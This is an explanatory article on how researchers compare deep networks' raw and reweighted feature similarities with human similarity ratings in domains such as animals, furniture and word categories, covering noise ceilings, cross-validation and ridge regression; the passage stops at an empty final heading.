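# How well deep networks predict human similarity judgments within one domain, and what the need for reweighting shows

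## How a network's similarities are compared with people's

A deep neural network is a computer model built from layers of simple units, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. In an image network, the first layer takes in pixels. Engineers usually train the network to name the object shown, and as they do, activations in later layers come to depend on larger and more abstract properties of the picture. Nobody can observe a person's concept of a dog or a chair directly, so for decades psychologists have asked people how alike things seem and inferred their concepts from the answers. To compare a network with people, researchers give it the same pictures, compute how similar its activations are for each pair, and check whether the pairs that people find similar also produce similar activations.

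People argue over the results because researchers offer them as evidence that trained networks share human concepts. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) asked whether vision systems "see the world in the same way that humans do". From similarity scores, they concluded that the concepts most important to human similarity judgments can be recovered from networks' activations, while less important ones, such as sport and royalty, are harder to recover. Such conclusions depend heavily on how researchers compute the scores and whether they first fit the network to human answers.

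### Asking people

The most direct way to measure how similar two images seem to people is to ask them for a numerical rating. For *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) gathered six sets of 120 photographs. Most sets covered one domain, meaning a single everyday category such as animals or furniture. Online participants rated pairs within a set from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). Each set had 7,140 pairs, and each pair received ten ratings, for a total of 71,400 ratings per set.

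One person's rating of 7 may be another's 5, and each rating tends to influence the next. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, preferred relative judgments for the second reason. Some participants saw a query photograph of a bird and chose which of two reference photographs was more like it. Others chose the two most similar of eight references, which yields twelve comparisons because each of the two chosen photographs is judged more similar than each of the six others. The birds came from four families (orioles, warblers, sparrows and cardinals), with four species per family and thirteen photographs of each species. The full dataset contains 112,784 comparisons.

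In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. Muttenthaler and colleagues used 1.46 million such choices, which Martin Hebart and colleagues had collected from 5,301 people with pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. The three images always show different kinds of object, so a trial might show a cat, a dog and a candelabra. This limits what the task can show about a single domain, because a network whose activations separate animals from household goods will match people on many of these trials even if it carries no information about how two birds differ.

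### From activations to a similarity matrix

Researchers feed a network one picture and record the activations at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, called the picture's feature vector. Peterson and colleagues mostly used the last hidden layer, just before the network's scores for its labels. In VGG, the network that matched their participants best, this layer gives 4,096 numbers per image. VGG was trained on 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, without any similarity ratings.

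Raw similarity is similarity computed from these features as they stand, with nothing fitted to human data. In its basic form it is an inner product:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

Here $f_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ for image $i$. The sum is large when the two images have high values on the same features and low values on the same others.

In a made-up network with two features, the first is 3 for a bird on a branch and −3 for a bird on the ground, and the second is 1 for a sparrow and −1 for a warbler. A sparrow on a branch is then (3, 1), a warbler on a branch is (3, −1), and a sparrow on the ground is (−3, 1). The raw similarity is 9 − 1 = 8 for the sparrow and warbler on branches, and −9 + 1 = −8 for the two sparrows. Because the first feature has larger values, the sparrow on a branch scores as more similar to the warbler than to the other sparrow, even though the second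 feature separates the species without error.

The network's similarities for every pair of images form a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per image. People's averaged ratings form a second matrix of the same shape. The comparison uses only the entries below the diagonal, because the entries above it repeat them. Neuroscientists usually fill these tables with dissimilarities instead.

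The similarity calculation varies between studies. Muttenthaler and colleagues divide each inner product by the lengths of the two vectors, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. Peterson and colleagues first adjust every feature to have mean zero and equal spread. Attarian and colleagues object to setting the mean to zero because it changes the angles between vectors, and the original classifier depends on those angles. None of these steps uses human judgments, so all the results count as raw.

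### The scores and their limits

Studies in this area commonly use three kinds of score. Variance explained, or R², is the share of the variation in human ratings that the network's similarities account for. In a raw comparison, it is the square of the ordinary correlation. Rank correlation measures how closely the network's similarities and the human ratings agree on the order of the pairs, regardless of the sizes of the similarities. If human ratings rose with the cube of a network's similarities, the rank correlation would be perfect but R² would be below 1. Choice accuracy is the share of trials on which the network's choice matches the person's. For an odd-one-out trial, researchers find the most similar pair among the three images' feature vectors and treat the remaining image as the network's choice.

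These numbers can't be converted into one another, and even similar accuracies at predicting people's choices can mean very different things. VGG's raw similarities matched 67.8% of the bird choices that Attarian and colleagues studied. Guessing would match 50%, so the network got a little over a third of the way from chance to a perfect score. On the odd-one-out data, guessing would match a third of answers, and no model could match more than about 67%.

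The choice of score can also change which model ranks first. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, simulated data from a known model and ranked several candidate models by how well they matched the data. Kendall's tau-a, a rank correlation, placed the true model first, but the more common Spearman correlation placed two cruder models significantly ahead of it. Those two models assigned the same value to many pairs, and the two formulas treat such ties differently.

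The limit of about 67% on odd-one-out choices is a noise ceiling, the best score a model could reach given how much people agree with one another. Suppose 25 people see a knife, a table and a candelabra, and 15 of them pick the table as the odd one out. A model that picks the table agrees with 60% of them, the highest score possible for that triplet. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and used them to estimate the ceiling at 67.22%.

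For correlations, Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling. The upper bound comes from correlating each person's matrix with the average of everyone's, which overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person's own noise. Leaving that person out of the average gives the lower bound, which is too low because the average of a limited group is still noisy.

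Peterson and colleagues instead report how reliable their raters were in each domain, with figures of 0.90 for animals and 0.57 for fruits. Reliability is only a rough ceiling on a model's R², but an R² of 0.5 would be close to it for fruits and far below it for animals. After fitting, their model slightly exceeded the reliability figure on furniture (0.67 against 0.65) and on a set that mixed categories (0.72 against 0.70). This is probably because comparing raters with each other involves noise on both sides, while a model adds none.

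### Testing weights on pairs or on images

Agreement rises when researchers weight the features to match human ratings. But with 4,096 weights and 7,140 averaged ratings, the model can easily overfit, meaning that the weights capture accidents of the data and the agreement disappears on new data. Researchers usually guard against this with cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, fit the weights on all but one, test them on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been tested. Similarity data can be divided in more than one way.

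A pair-split test holds out pairs of images, but each image in a held-out pair may still appear in the fitting data with other partners. Suppose one of 120 bird photographs shows a sparrow with its back to the camera, and people rate it unlike nearly all the others. By chance, it is also the only photograph with a red feeder in the background. It belongs to 119 pairs, and if researchers hold out a sixth of all pairs at random, about 99 of those 119 stay in the fitting data. The fit can then lower this photograph's predicted similarities by changing the weight on a feature that responds to red feeders. This change also corrects the predictions for the 20 or so held-out pairs, so the test score rises even though the change reflects only one photograph.

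An image-disjoint test uses only images that played no part in fitting the weights, so a good score cannot come from tuning the weights to the test images. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, also hold out people, so the score cannot come from fitting the habits of particular raters either.

Simulations also show that an analysis can find false differences between models if it ignores chance in the choice of images. In one simulation, two models were equally good over a pool of 1,000 images, and each experiment used a smaller sample from it. Statistical tests that allowed for chance in the choice of people, but not of images, wrongly found a difference in up to 60% of runs.

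The stricter test uses fewer of the ratings. Holding out 20 of 120 images leaves 4,950 pairs for fitting and only 190 for testing, and the 2,000 pairs with one image from each group go unused. A lower score might then partly reflect having fewer ratings to fit. Attarian and colleagues checked for this by keeping the fitting set about the same size under both tests, and accuracy was still lower on new images. Peterson and colleagues report their main fitted scores from a pair-split test and include an image-disjoint test as a control.

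### What "present in the network" can mean

The claim that a network contains the distinction between sparrows and warblers might mean that the distinction is decodable, so that a simple fitted map can read it out of the features. Researchers test this by training a small classifier, or probe, on the feature vectors of labelled sparrows and warblers and trying it on new photographs. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, call decodability "sensitivity" and point out that a probe's accuracy gives only a lower bound on it. The probe may be too simple for the form the information takes, or may have been trained on too few examples.

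A model's accuracy on questions may differ from how well the answers can be decoded from its features. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, got 94.84% of multiple-choice questions about aircraft types right, while a linear probe on its visual features reached 62.07%. Some of that gap may arise because multiple choice narrows the candidates. A similarity score computed after fitting mainly measures what can be decoded from the features, because fitting can bring out a distinction that is faint in their raw form.

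A stronger claim is that the distinction dominates raw similarity, so that sparrows are closer to other sparrows than to warblers without any fitting. The two-feature network above passes the first test perfectly but fails this one. Something similar happens in real networks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two facts about a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy fact was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to output both without error on new strings.

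Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy fact accounted for over 50% of the variance in activations and the hard one for about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). In similarity analysis, a network that computed both facts looked much like one that computed only the easy fact and very unlike one that computed only the hard fact. A weak raw score for sparrows and warblers is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't represent the difference between them.

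High scores can also mislead. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular measures amount to average agreement across many possible linear readouts, so two systems can score well and still disagree on a particular readout. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a model could reach a ceiling based on agreement between individuals and still miss part of what those individuals compute. In their experiments, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled a network trained on easy tasks more than they resembled each other, even though the easy-task network could not do the hard tasks at all.

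Finally, the claim might be that the network uses the distinction to produce its outputs. A classifier with the single label "songbird" for both families could represent the difference between them, even prominently, and still give the same outputs if that difference were erased. Pohl and colleagues argue that use is causal, and is best established by intervening on the activations and observing the downstream effects. Computing a similarity score doesn't involve intervening on the network, so neither a raw nor a fitted score can show whether the network uses a distinction.

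In practice, a network does not always use the information that can be decoded from its features. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL on photographs of 200 bird species. It answered 65.5% of four-choice questions about the species correctly. Linear probes on its visual features did better, though they were trained on labelled examples of the birds.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) edited pictures, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg, and asked a smaller Qwen model to count the legs. Across 197 pairs, the model answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the edited ones. In about half of the cases where it gave the familiar count for an edited picture, a probe on a middle layer assigned the true count a probability above 50%. They then intervened by copying the model's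 internal state from the edited picture into its run on the ordinary one, one layer at a time. Copying early or middle layers barely changed the answer, but the effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36. They copied the state only at the end of the prompt, so information held at other positions in the middle layers may still have contributed.

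## What the raw comparison shows within a single domain

Comparisons within single domains began with animals. In *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016) cropped 120 colour photographs to the animal's face or body and collected similarity ratings from 209 people, who gave about 340 each on average. Their larger study, whose journal version appeared in 2018, added automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and "various", a set meant to cut across categories. More than 1,200 people took part in it.

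Peterson and colleagues recorded features from four image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, all trained on the same labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. They added BiGAN, a network trained to generate and encode those photographs without using the labels. As a baseline they used HOG and SIFT, hand-built image descriptions that were popular before deep learning. HOG records the directions of edges in each part of an image, and SIFT describes small distinctive patches in a way that tolerates changes of size. The networks date from 2012 to 2016, so the scores describe networks of that period.

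### Raw scores by domain

VGG had the highest raw score in every domain. Its R² appears below beside the reliability of the human ratings.

| Domain | VGG's raw R² | Rater reliability | Raw R² as a share of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.90 | 64% |
| Vehicles | 0.51 | 0.83 | 61% |
| Mixed set | 0.37 | 0.70 | 53% |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.57 | 47% |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.62 | 44% |
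| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.65 | 29% |

Peterson and colleagues don't give the units of the reliability column, so it isn't clear whether the two columns are comparable. If the figures are ordinary correlations between the average ratings of two groups of people, they can be compared with R² without squaring, under standard test theory. If two groups' averages correlate at 0.65, a perfect model of what the groups share would reach an R² of 0.65 against either average, since the model adds no noise. If the figures are already squared correlations, the maximum R² is higher, at about 0.81 for furniture.

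Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2025), in *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, reused the six sets and put the highest correlation a model could reach at 0.80 for furniture and 0.75 for fruits. Those values are close to the square roots of 0.65 and 0.57, so they evidently read the column as R². This reading changes the shares in the last column, lowering furniture from 29% to about 24%, but not the order of the domains.

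Noisy ratings explain only part of the low scores. People agreed with each other slightly more about furniture than about fruits or vegetables, yet VGG predicted their furniture ratings worst.

The narrowness of the domains does not fully explain the low scores. A network that learned to separate a thousand kinds of object might do well when the pictures differ in kind and badly when they all show chairs and tables. If that were the whole problem, the mixed set should have scored highest, but it scores well below animals and vehicles, even after allowing for its less reliable ratings.

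The domains also differ in how narrow they are. Truong and colleagues point out that the "automobiles" include horses, sleds and cranes, and rename the set "transportation". Peterson and colleagues deliberately included several animals of the same species, so the animal set contains pairs such as two zebras, which people and networks both match easily. Such pairs may explain part of the high animal score. Each domain also has only one set of 120 photographs, and a different set could have changed any of these numbers.

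VGG's training might favour animals too, since 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are dog breeds. The evidence for this is mixed. The animal set contains no dogs, and when Truong and colleagues ran a 16-layer VGG on it, all three researchers accepted the network's top label for only 57 of the 120 photographs. They also tested a copy of the network trained on Ecoset, a different image collection. Its similarities predicted human ratings about as well as the ImageNet version's did, and the ImageNet version did better on furniture. So the weak furniture score probably isn't due only to ImageNet's list of labels.

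### Why the animal score changed from 0.43 to 0.58

In 2016, Peterson and colleagues reported a raw R² of 0.43 for VGG on animals, against 0.58 in the larger study. Both studies appear to use the same animal ratings, because the researchers describe the 2016 work as preliminary results from the animal domain. They don't explain the difference in R² in either paper.

There are two plausible causes. They named the network as VGG16 in 2016 and only as VGG later, so they may have switched to the 19-layer variant. They also adjusted every feature to mean zero and equal spread in the larger study, and their 2016 description mentions no such step. (They describe feeding images into the network differently as well, but this may be only a matter of wording, since these networks need the two-dimensional layout of the image.)

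Normalisation seems a more likely cause than a change in the network. After fitting, VGG's score on animals was 0.84 both times, which would be a coincidence if the network had changed. Rescaling the features alters raw similarity, but fitted weights can largely undo the rescaling. They can't fully undo the shift to a mean of zero, so this argument is only suggestive.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the first feature responds to any animal and the second to stripes, and that two zebras both have the values (10, 1) while a horse has (12, 0). The inner product is 101 for the two zebras and 120 for a zebra and the horse. A zebra therefore scores as more similar to the horse than to the other zebra, because the horse has a larger value on the feature all three share. After normalisation over these three animals, the inner product is 1 for the two zebras and −2 for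 a zebra and the horse.

Normalising within a domain removes whatever every member has in common. The result still counts as raw, but this step tunes the features to the set of images. Without it, animals might have scored only a little above the mixed set's 0.37, although the mixed set's score would probably have changed too. Other choices mattered much less. Peterson and colleagues got essentially identical results with Euclidean distance in place of the inner product.

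### Missing clusters and a missing tree

An R² of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76, which seems like good agreement. To see where the remaining disagreement lay, Peterson and colleagues plotted the animal similarities in two ways. Multidimensional scaling places the photographs on a plane so that less similar pairs lie further apart. Hierarchical clustering starts with each photograph as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one is left. The sequence of merges forms a tree.

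People's similarity ratings produced well-separated clusters on the plane and a tree that resembled an intuitive taxonomy, in which Peterson and colleagues (2016) counted nine interpretable clusters. VGG's raw similarities produced neither the clusters nor the taxonomy. Zebras still lay beside other zebras, but the major divisions between kinds of animal were missing.

The raw features therefore did better at matching animals of the same species than at grouping species into families. Peterson and colleagues also used raw similarities to divide a second set of 120 animal photographs into three groups. Primates were grouped with four-legged animals, and small land animals with marine ones.

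Classification training may be part of the reason. ImageNet puts lions and tigers in different classes, just as it does lions and teapots. Training rewards a network for telling both pairs apart, but does not directly reward it for representing the big cats as similar.

It is less clear how much to read into the pictures. The plot reduces VGG's 4,096-dimensional features to two dimensions, so clusters that exist in the features may not appear in it. The tree doesn't have this problem because the clustering doesn't reduce the features to two dimensions first. But Peterson and colleagues judged both pictures by eye, without measuring how clustered or tree-like they were. They also published them only for animals, so the pictures don't show whether the raw furniture features lost a similar hierarchy or failed in some other way. Peterson and colleagues do cite a 2017 follow-up by Jozwik and colleagues,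 who found that deep networks' features lacked important information about categories.

The same gap appears in brains. Peterson and colleagues discuss earlier work by Mur and colleagues (2013), who tried to predict people's similarity judgments from activity in the human inferior temporal cortex, which helps recognise objects. The predictions partly succeeded but missed the main category distinctions, and activity in the human region was closer to activity in the corresponding monkey region than to people's judgments. So a visual system can support object recognition even if its raw similarities don't follow the categories people use when they rate pictures. The lack of a category tree in a network's raw similarities is therefore weak evidence that the network sees objects in an alien way.

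### Which networks and which layers fit best

The 2016 study gives the cleanest raw comparison between models, though only for animals. The R² was 0.43 for VGG, 0.35 for GoogLeNet, 0.32 for CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet) and 0.008 for HOG and SIFT combined. HOG and SIFT describe edges and local patches, which alone predict almost none of the variation in the ratings, so nearly all of the networks' agreement with people comes from what the networks learned. Classification accuracy does not fully explain the ranking, because VGG and GoogLeNet both make roughly half as many errors as AlexNet on ImageNet, but GoogLeNet's R² is much closer to CaffeNet's than to VGG's.

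Truong and colleagues report a similar failure for LPIPS, an image-similarity measure fitted to human judgments about slightly distorted copies of a picture. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.15 for animals and 0.07 for furniture. Vegetables were the exception at 0.40, perhaps because people judge them more by colour and texture.

Across all six domains, Peterson and colleagues found that most of the classifiers scored close together, with VGG slightly ahead on average. BiGAN, which learned without labels, did worse than even HOG and SIFT. The caption to their chart describes the features as weighted, so the gaps between raw scores may be different. Later evidence suggests that a network does not need labels to match people. Truong and colleagues tested a network trained without labels by a method called Barlow Twins, which teaches a network to give similar features to two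 altered copies of the same image. After they discarded the features that hurt agreement with people, it beat all the ordinary classifiers on the mixed set. BiGAN may have done poorly more because of how it learned, or because it had only 200 features, than because it lacked labels.

Peterson and colleagues also compared the layers of AlexNet. Agreement with people rose with depth, peaked at the last hidden layer in all six domains, and fell at the network's final outputs. They concluded that the judgments depend on "relatively high-level, yet non-semantic information". The drop makes sense in the extreme case where the output is a single label. Two pictures then count as either the same or different, so a photograph labeled "sofa" is no more similar to one labeled "armchair" than to one labeled "lamp".

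The layer comparison used fitted features, so it can't show which layer has the best raw similarities. Fitting also favors layers with more features, which may account for some of the drop from AlexNet's last hidden layer, with 4,096 features, to its output layer, with 1,000. The rise through the earlier layers is harder to attribute to fitting. In the 2016 study, which also used fitted features, the last two fully connected layers of CaffeNet did much better than the three convolutional layers before them, where each unit responds to only part of the image.

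### The same comparison with words

Using words avoids differences in pose, lighting and background between photographs, which may make a network's similarity judgments differ from people's even when both identify the objects correctly. Russell Richie, Sudeep Bhatia and colleagues collected similarity ratings for 198 words in eight categories, with 20 to 30 words in each. *Comparing in context* (Apallius de Vos, van den Boogerd and colleagues, 2022) reports that 365 people rated pairs from 1 to 7. "Hat" and "overalls" averaged 1.5, "coat" and "gloves" 3.3, and "coat" and "jacket" 6.4. According to *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings* (2023), each person rated pairs from a single category, and in most categories saw only some of the pairs, so researchers can analyse group averages but not individuals.

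Apallius de Vos and colleagues compared these ratings with the raw cosine similarity of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model learns from text. Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector based on the words that often appear near it. GPT-2 and BERT, which are larger language models, can give the same word different vectors in different sentences. The scores below are ordinary correlations, not R².

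| Word pairs | word2vec | GloVe | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Professions | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Sports | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Clothing | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Furniture | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Vegetables | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Fruit | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Birds | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
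| Average of the eight | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| WordSim-353 (mixed pairs) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| SimLex-999 nouns (mixed pairs) | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Raw similarity within a category predicts human judgments poorly here too, with an average correlation of 0.40, or an R² of about 0.16. All four models did better on the two collections of mixed pairs, though word2vec and GloVe did only slightly better on SimLex-999. This seems to support the narrowness explanation better than the photographs do, but the mixed collections also differ in their words and raters.

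The differences between categories partly match those for photographs. Word2vec does best on vehicles, where its correlation of 0.72 gives an R² of 0.52, almost the same as VGG's 0.51. Like VGG, it does poorly on furniture, fruit and vegetables. Word2vec is trained on text, not pictures, so the overlap suggests that part of the difficulty comes from these domains or from how people judge them. GloVe fits the pattern less well, since it scores higher on furniture than on sports and clothing. The scores are also noisy because they are averages over small held-out portions of the data, with fewer than 40 pairs in each portion for furniture and vegetables.

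In a broader comparison in 2021, Richie and Bhatia paired nine kinds of word vector with seven similarity formulas. Among the formulas without fitted weights, cosine and Pearson correlation did best overall. Vectors based on free association, where people say the first word that comes to mind, often did better than vectors learned from text. Fitting weights made more difference than the choice of formula, and models with weights fitted to a category's ratings predicted people's judgments substantially better than any unweighted model.

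Apallius de Vos and colleagues fitted a full linear transformation, which can mix features as well as rescale them. On held-out pairs, the average correlation within categories rose from 0.40 to 0.48 for word2vec and from 0.29 to 0.51 for GPT-2. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same held-out scores to choose the best of nine training settings. BERT changed the most, from 0.10 to 0.43. A linear map could get a moderate match from its vectors, even though their raw similarities barely predicted which birds or vegetables people find alike.

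## How reweighting works and how much it adds

To compute raw similarity, researchers multiply two images' values on each feature and add up the products. Reweighting multiplies each product by a weight before adding:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

Each feature $k$ has one weight $w_k$, which is the same for every pair of images. A larger weight makes agreement on that feature count for more, and a weight of zero removes the feature. Setting every weight to 1 gives the raw similarity.

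Psychologists used similar formulas long before deep networks. In a 1979 model by Shepard and Arabie, an object either has a property or lacks it, and the similarity of two objects is the sum of the weights of the properties they share. Researchers had to infer both the properties and the weights from people's ratings, which is difficult even for simple objects. Peterson and colleagues took the features from a trained network instead, so they only had to fit the weights.

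### Fitting the weights by regression

With the features fixed, finding the weights is an ordinary linear regression. Each pair of photographs is one observation, its average rating is the outcome, and the 4,096 products $f_{ik} f_{jk}$ are the predictors. The predicted similarity is a weighted sum of these products, which researchers can compute in advance. A search for the weights that minimize squared error therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

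An example with three pieces of furniture shows what the weights can do. Suppose a network has a material feature, which is 2 for wood and −2 for metal, and a form feature, which is 1 for a chair and −1 for a table.

| Pair | Material product | Form product | Raw similarity | With weights 0.1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden chair, metal chair | −4 | 1 | −3 | 1.6 |
| Wooden chair, wooden table | 4 | −1 | 3 | −1.6 |
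| Metal chair, wooden table | −4 | −1 | −5 | −2.4 |

In the raw similarities, the wooden chair is closer to the wooden table than to the metal chair, because the values for material are larger than those for form. Multiplying material by 0.1 and form by 2 makes the two chairs the closest pair. The network already separates chairs from tables, and the weights only change how much that difference counts.

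If the form feature is deleted, only the material products remain. With any positive weight, the two chairs score below zero and the two wooden objects score above it, so the chairs can't be the more similar pair. A weight of −0.4 gives 1.6 for the chairs and −1.6 for the wooden pair, exactly as before, but it does so by making a shared material lower the similarity score. The metal chair and the wooden table, which have nothing in common, now also score 1.6, and two identical wooden chairs would score −1.6. Someone who had ratings for only the first two pairs would think the fit was perfect, even though the network no longer carries any information about form.

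So the sign of the weights affects what a good fit means. Positive weights amount to stretching or shrinking the features. For example, multiplying material by √0.1 and form by √2 and then computing raw similarity gives the numbers in the last column of the table. A negative weight has no real square root, so it doesn't correspond to any rescaling and is much harder to describe as a change of emphasis.

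Peterson and colleagues let the weights take either sign, because they needed only the predicted similarities and not a rescaled set of features. Attarian and colleagues object that closer agreement on a feature shouldn't make two things less alike, and they require the weights on single features to be non-negative. Kaniuth and Hebart (2022), in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, agree when each feature stands for a distinct property such as colour, but argue that when the features are merely units in a network, a negative weight may usefully offset something that too many other units respond to. They repeated some of their analyses with non-negative weights and got similar results, so negative weights probably don't produce most of the gain. Peterson and colleagues report no such check for their six domains.

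### Penalising large weights

Holding out a sixth of a domain's ratings leaves 5,950 for fitting 4,096 weights, or about one and a half ratings per weight, so ordinary regression would overfit badly.

Suppose two features both respond to fur and have nearly the same values across the animal photographs. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 predict almost the same similarities as weights of 50 and −49. But the second set magnifies the small differences between the features, which may then match noise in the ratings by chance. New ratings will contain different noise, so the match won't carry over to them.

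Ridge regression discourages such solutions by adding a penalty on the squared weights. The quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(r_{ij} - \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k w_k^2$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the average human rating and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights of 50 and −49 incur a penalty of 4,901λ, and weights of 0.5 and 0.5 a penalty of only 0.5λ. The extravagant pair survives only if it reduces the error by a great deal.

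If λ is too small, the weights fit noise, and if it is too large, they shrink towards zero and lose real differences between features. Researchers therefore try several values and keep the one whose weights best predict held-out ratings. Peterson and colleagues did this with six-fold cross-validation and chose values between about 2,000 and 9,000. The scale of λ depends on the number of pairs and the size of the products, so these large values don't necessarily mean heavy shrinkage.

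Peterson and colleagues describe only one round of cross-validation, so they apparently used the same held-out pairs to choose λ and to compute the final score. This favours the model, but probably only slightly, because λ is a single number. Kaniuth and Hebart avoid the problem by choosing the penalty using only the images that they fit the weights to, and scoring the weights on other images.

The penalty also makes the scale of the features important, because a feature with small values needs a large weight to have much effect, and the penalty discourages large weights. Peterson and colleagues say only that they z-scored the features, and later researchers have read this in two ways. Attarian and colleagues take it to mean adjusting each feature across the photographs. In *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*, Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues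 (2023) instead adjust each photograph's values across its features, and describe this as Peterson and colleagues' procedure. Their regression predicted worse in all six domains when they adjusted by feature. If their reading is right, the normalisation did not remove what all the animal photographs have in common, which would make it a weaker explanation for the rise in VGG's raw animal score from 0.43 to 0.58.

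### The gain in each domain

The fitted scores below come from Peterson and colleagues' pair-split test of VGG.

| Domain | Raw R² | R² after fitting | Rater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Vehicles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Mixed set | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Fitting the weights raises the average proportion of variance explained from 0.37 to 0.68, but the gain varies by domain. The animal score rises by less than half, while the furniture score more than triples. Peterson and colleagues write that fitting explained nearly twice the variance in every domain, which is about right only for the average. Furniture had by far the lowest raw score, but after fitting it scores higher than fruits and vegetables, so a low raw score is a poor guide to how well fitted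 weights can do.

The fitted animal similarities also recovered nearly all of the clusters and the family tree that were missing from the raw ones. Peterson and colleagues again judged this by eye.

To check that the high scores did not come simply from fitting 4,096 weights, they ran the same procedure on scrambled predictors. In one version they shuffled the rows, so that each rating was matched with another pair's products. In another they shuffled the products within each row, so that a given weight applied to different features for different pairs. A third version did both. R² stayed below 0.01 in all three.

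These controls rule out the crudest kind of overfitting, but they don't test whether scores are higher because the fitting and test pairs share photographs. Shuffling the rows separates each photograph from its own ratings, so the fit can't learn anything about individual photographs. A more demanding control would give each photograph the features of another, chosen at random, and keep that assignment for all of its pairs. The features would then carry no correct information about what the photograph shows, but the fit could still learn which photographs people rate as unlike everything else. Kaniuth and Hebart ran a control of this kind and found average correlations of almost exactly zero, but they tested on new images, so their result can't show how much sharing photographs would raise a score. Peterson and colleagues' scores are lower in every domain when the fitting and test pairs share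 no photographs.

Reweighting also helps with other networks and other images. Kaniuth and Hebart used four more image sets, each with 84 to 118 pictures, which people had arranged in a circular arena by dragging similar pictures close together. They took features from seven layers each of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and tested the weights on new images. Across these 84 comparisons with human judgments, reweighting did significantly better than raw similarity in 59 and significantly worse in 5, so fitted weights can hurt on new images. When they added comparisons with brain activity, reweighting improved the match in 144 of 168 cases, 119 of them significantly. They also found that the advantage of reweighting grew with the number of images available.

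### Why two scores exceed the rater reliability

On furniture and the mixed set, the fitted R² is slightly higher than the reliability of the ratings, most likely because the reliability figures are lower than the true ceiling.

Peterson and colleagues don't say how they computed reliability. One common method is to split the raters of each pair into two groups, average each group's ratings, and correlate the averages. With ten raters per pair, each average would come from five people, but the model predicts the average of all ten, which is less noisy. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction, gives the reliability of the full average as $2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two groups' averages. This raises the ceiling from 0.65 to 0.79 for furniture and from 0.70 to 0.82 for the mixed set. If the published figures are already squared correlations, the ceilings are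 at least as high. Either way, both fitted scores are below their ceilings.

Habits of particular raters may also contribute. People could repeat the task as often as they liked, so someone who cared unusually strongly about colour may have rated many furniture pairs. That preference would lower the agreement between raters, but it would appear in both the fitting pairs and the held-out pairs, so the weights could capture it. Shared photographs make it easier for a model to approach the ceiling, but they don't help it predict noise in the ratings of a new pair.

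A model can also exceed the usual ceiling when researchers fit it separately to each person. That ceiling depends on how close each person is to the group average, and a model with its own weights for each person can get closer than the average does. Kaniuth and Hebart found that 21 of 168 reweighted comparisons exceeded the usual lower ceiling, and none exceeded a ceiling they recomputed with reweighting. This can't explain Peterson and colleagues' two scores, because they fitted one set of weights to averaged ratings. Researchers also can't recompute the ceiling this way for similarity ratings, which have no features to reweight.

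Averaging can also invalidate a ceiling. Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte reported that a well-known 2014 comparison of networks and brains wrongly included noise ceilings for the human data, because the analysis used data averaged across participants. A score near or above a published ceiling is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured everything people agree on.

### Letting features mix

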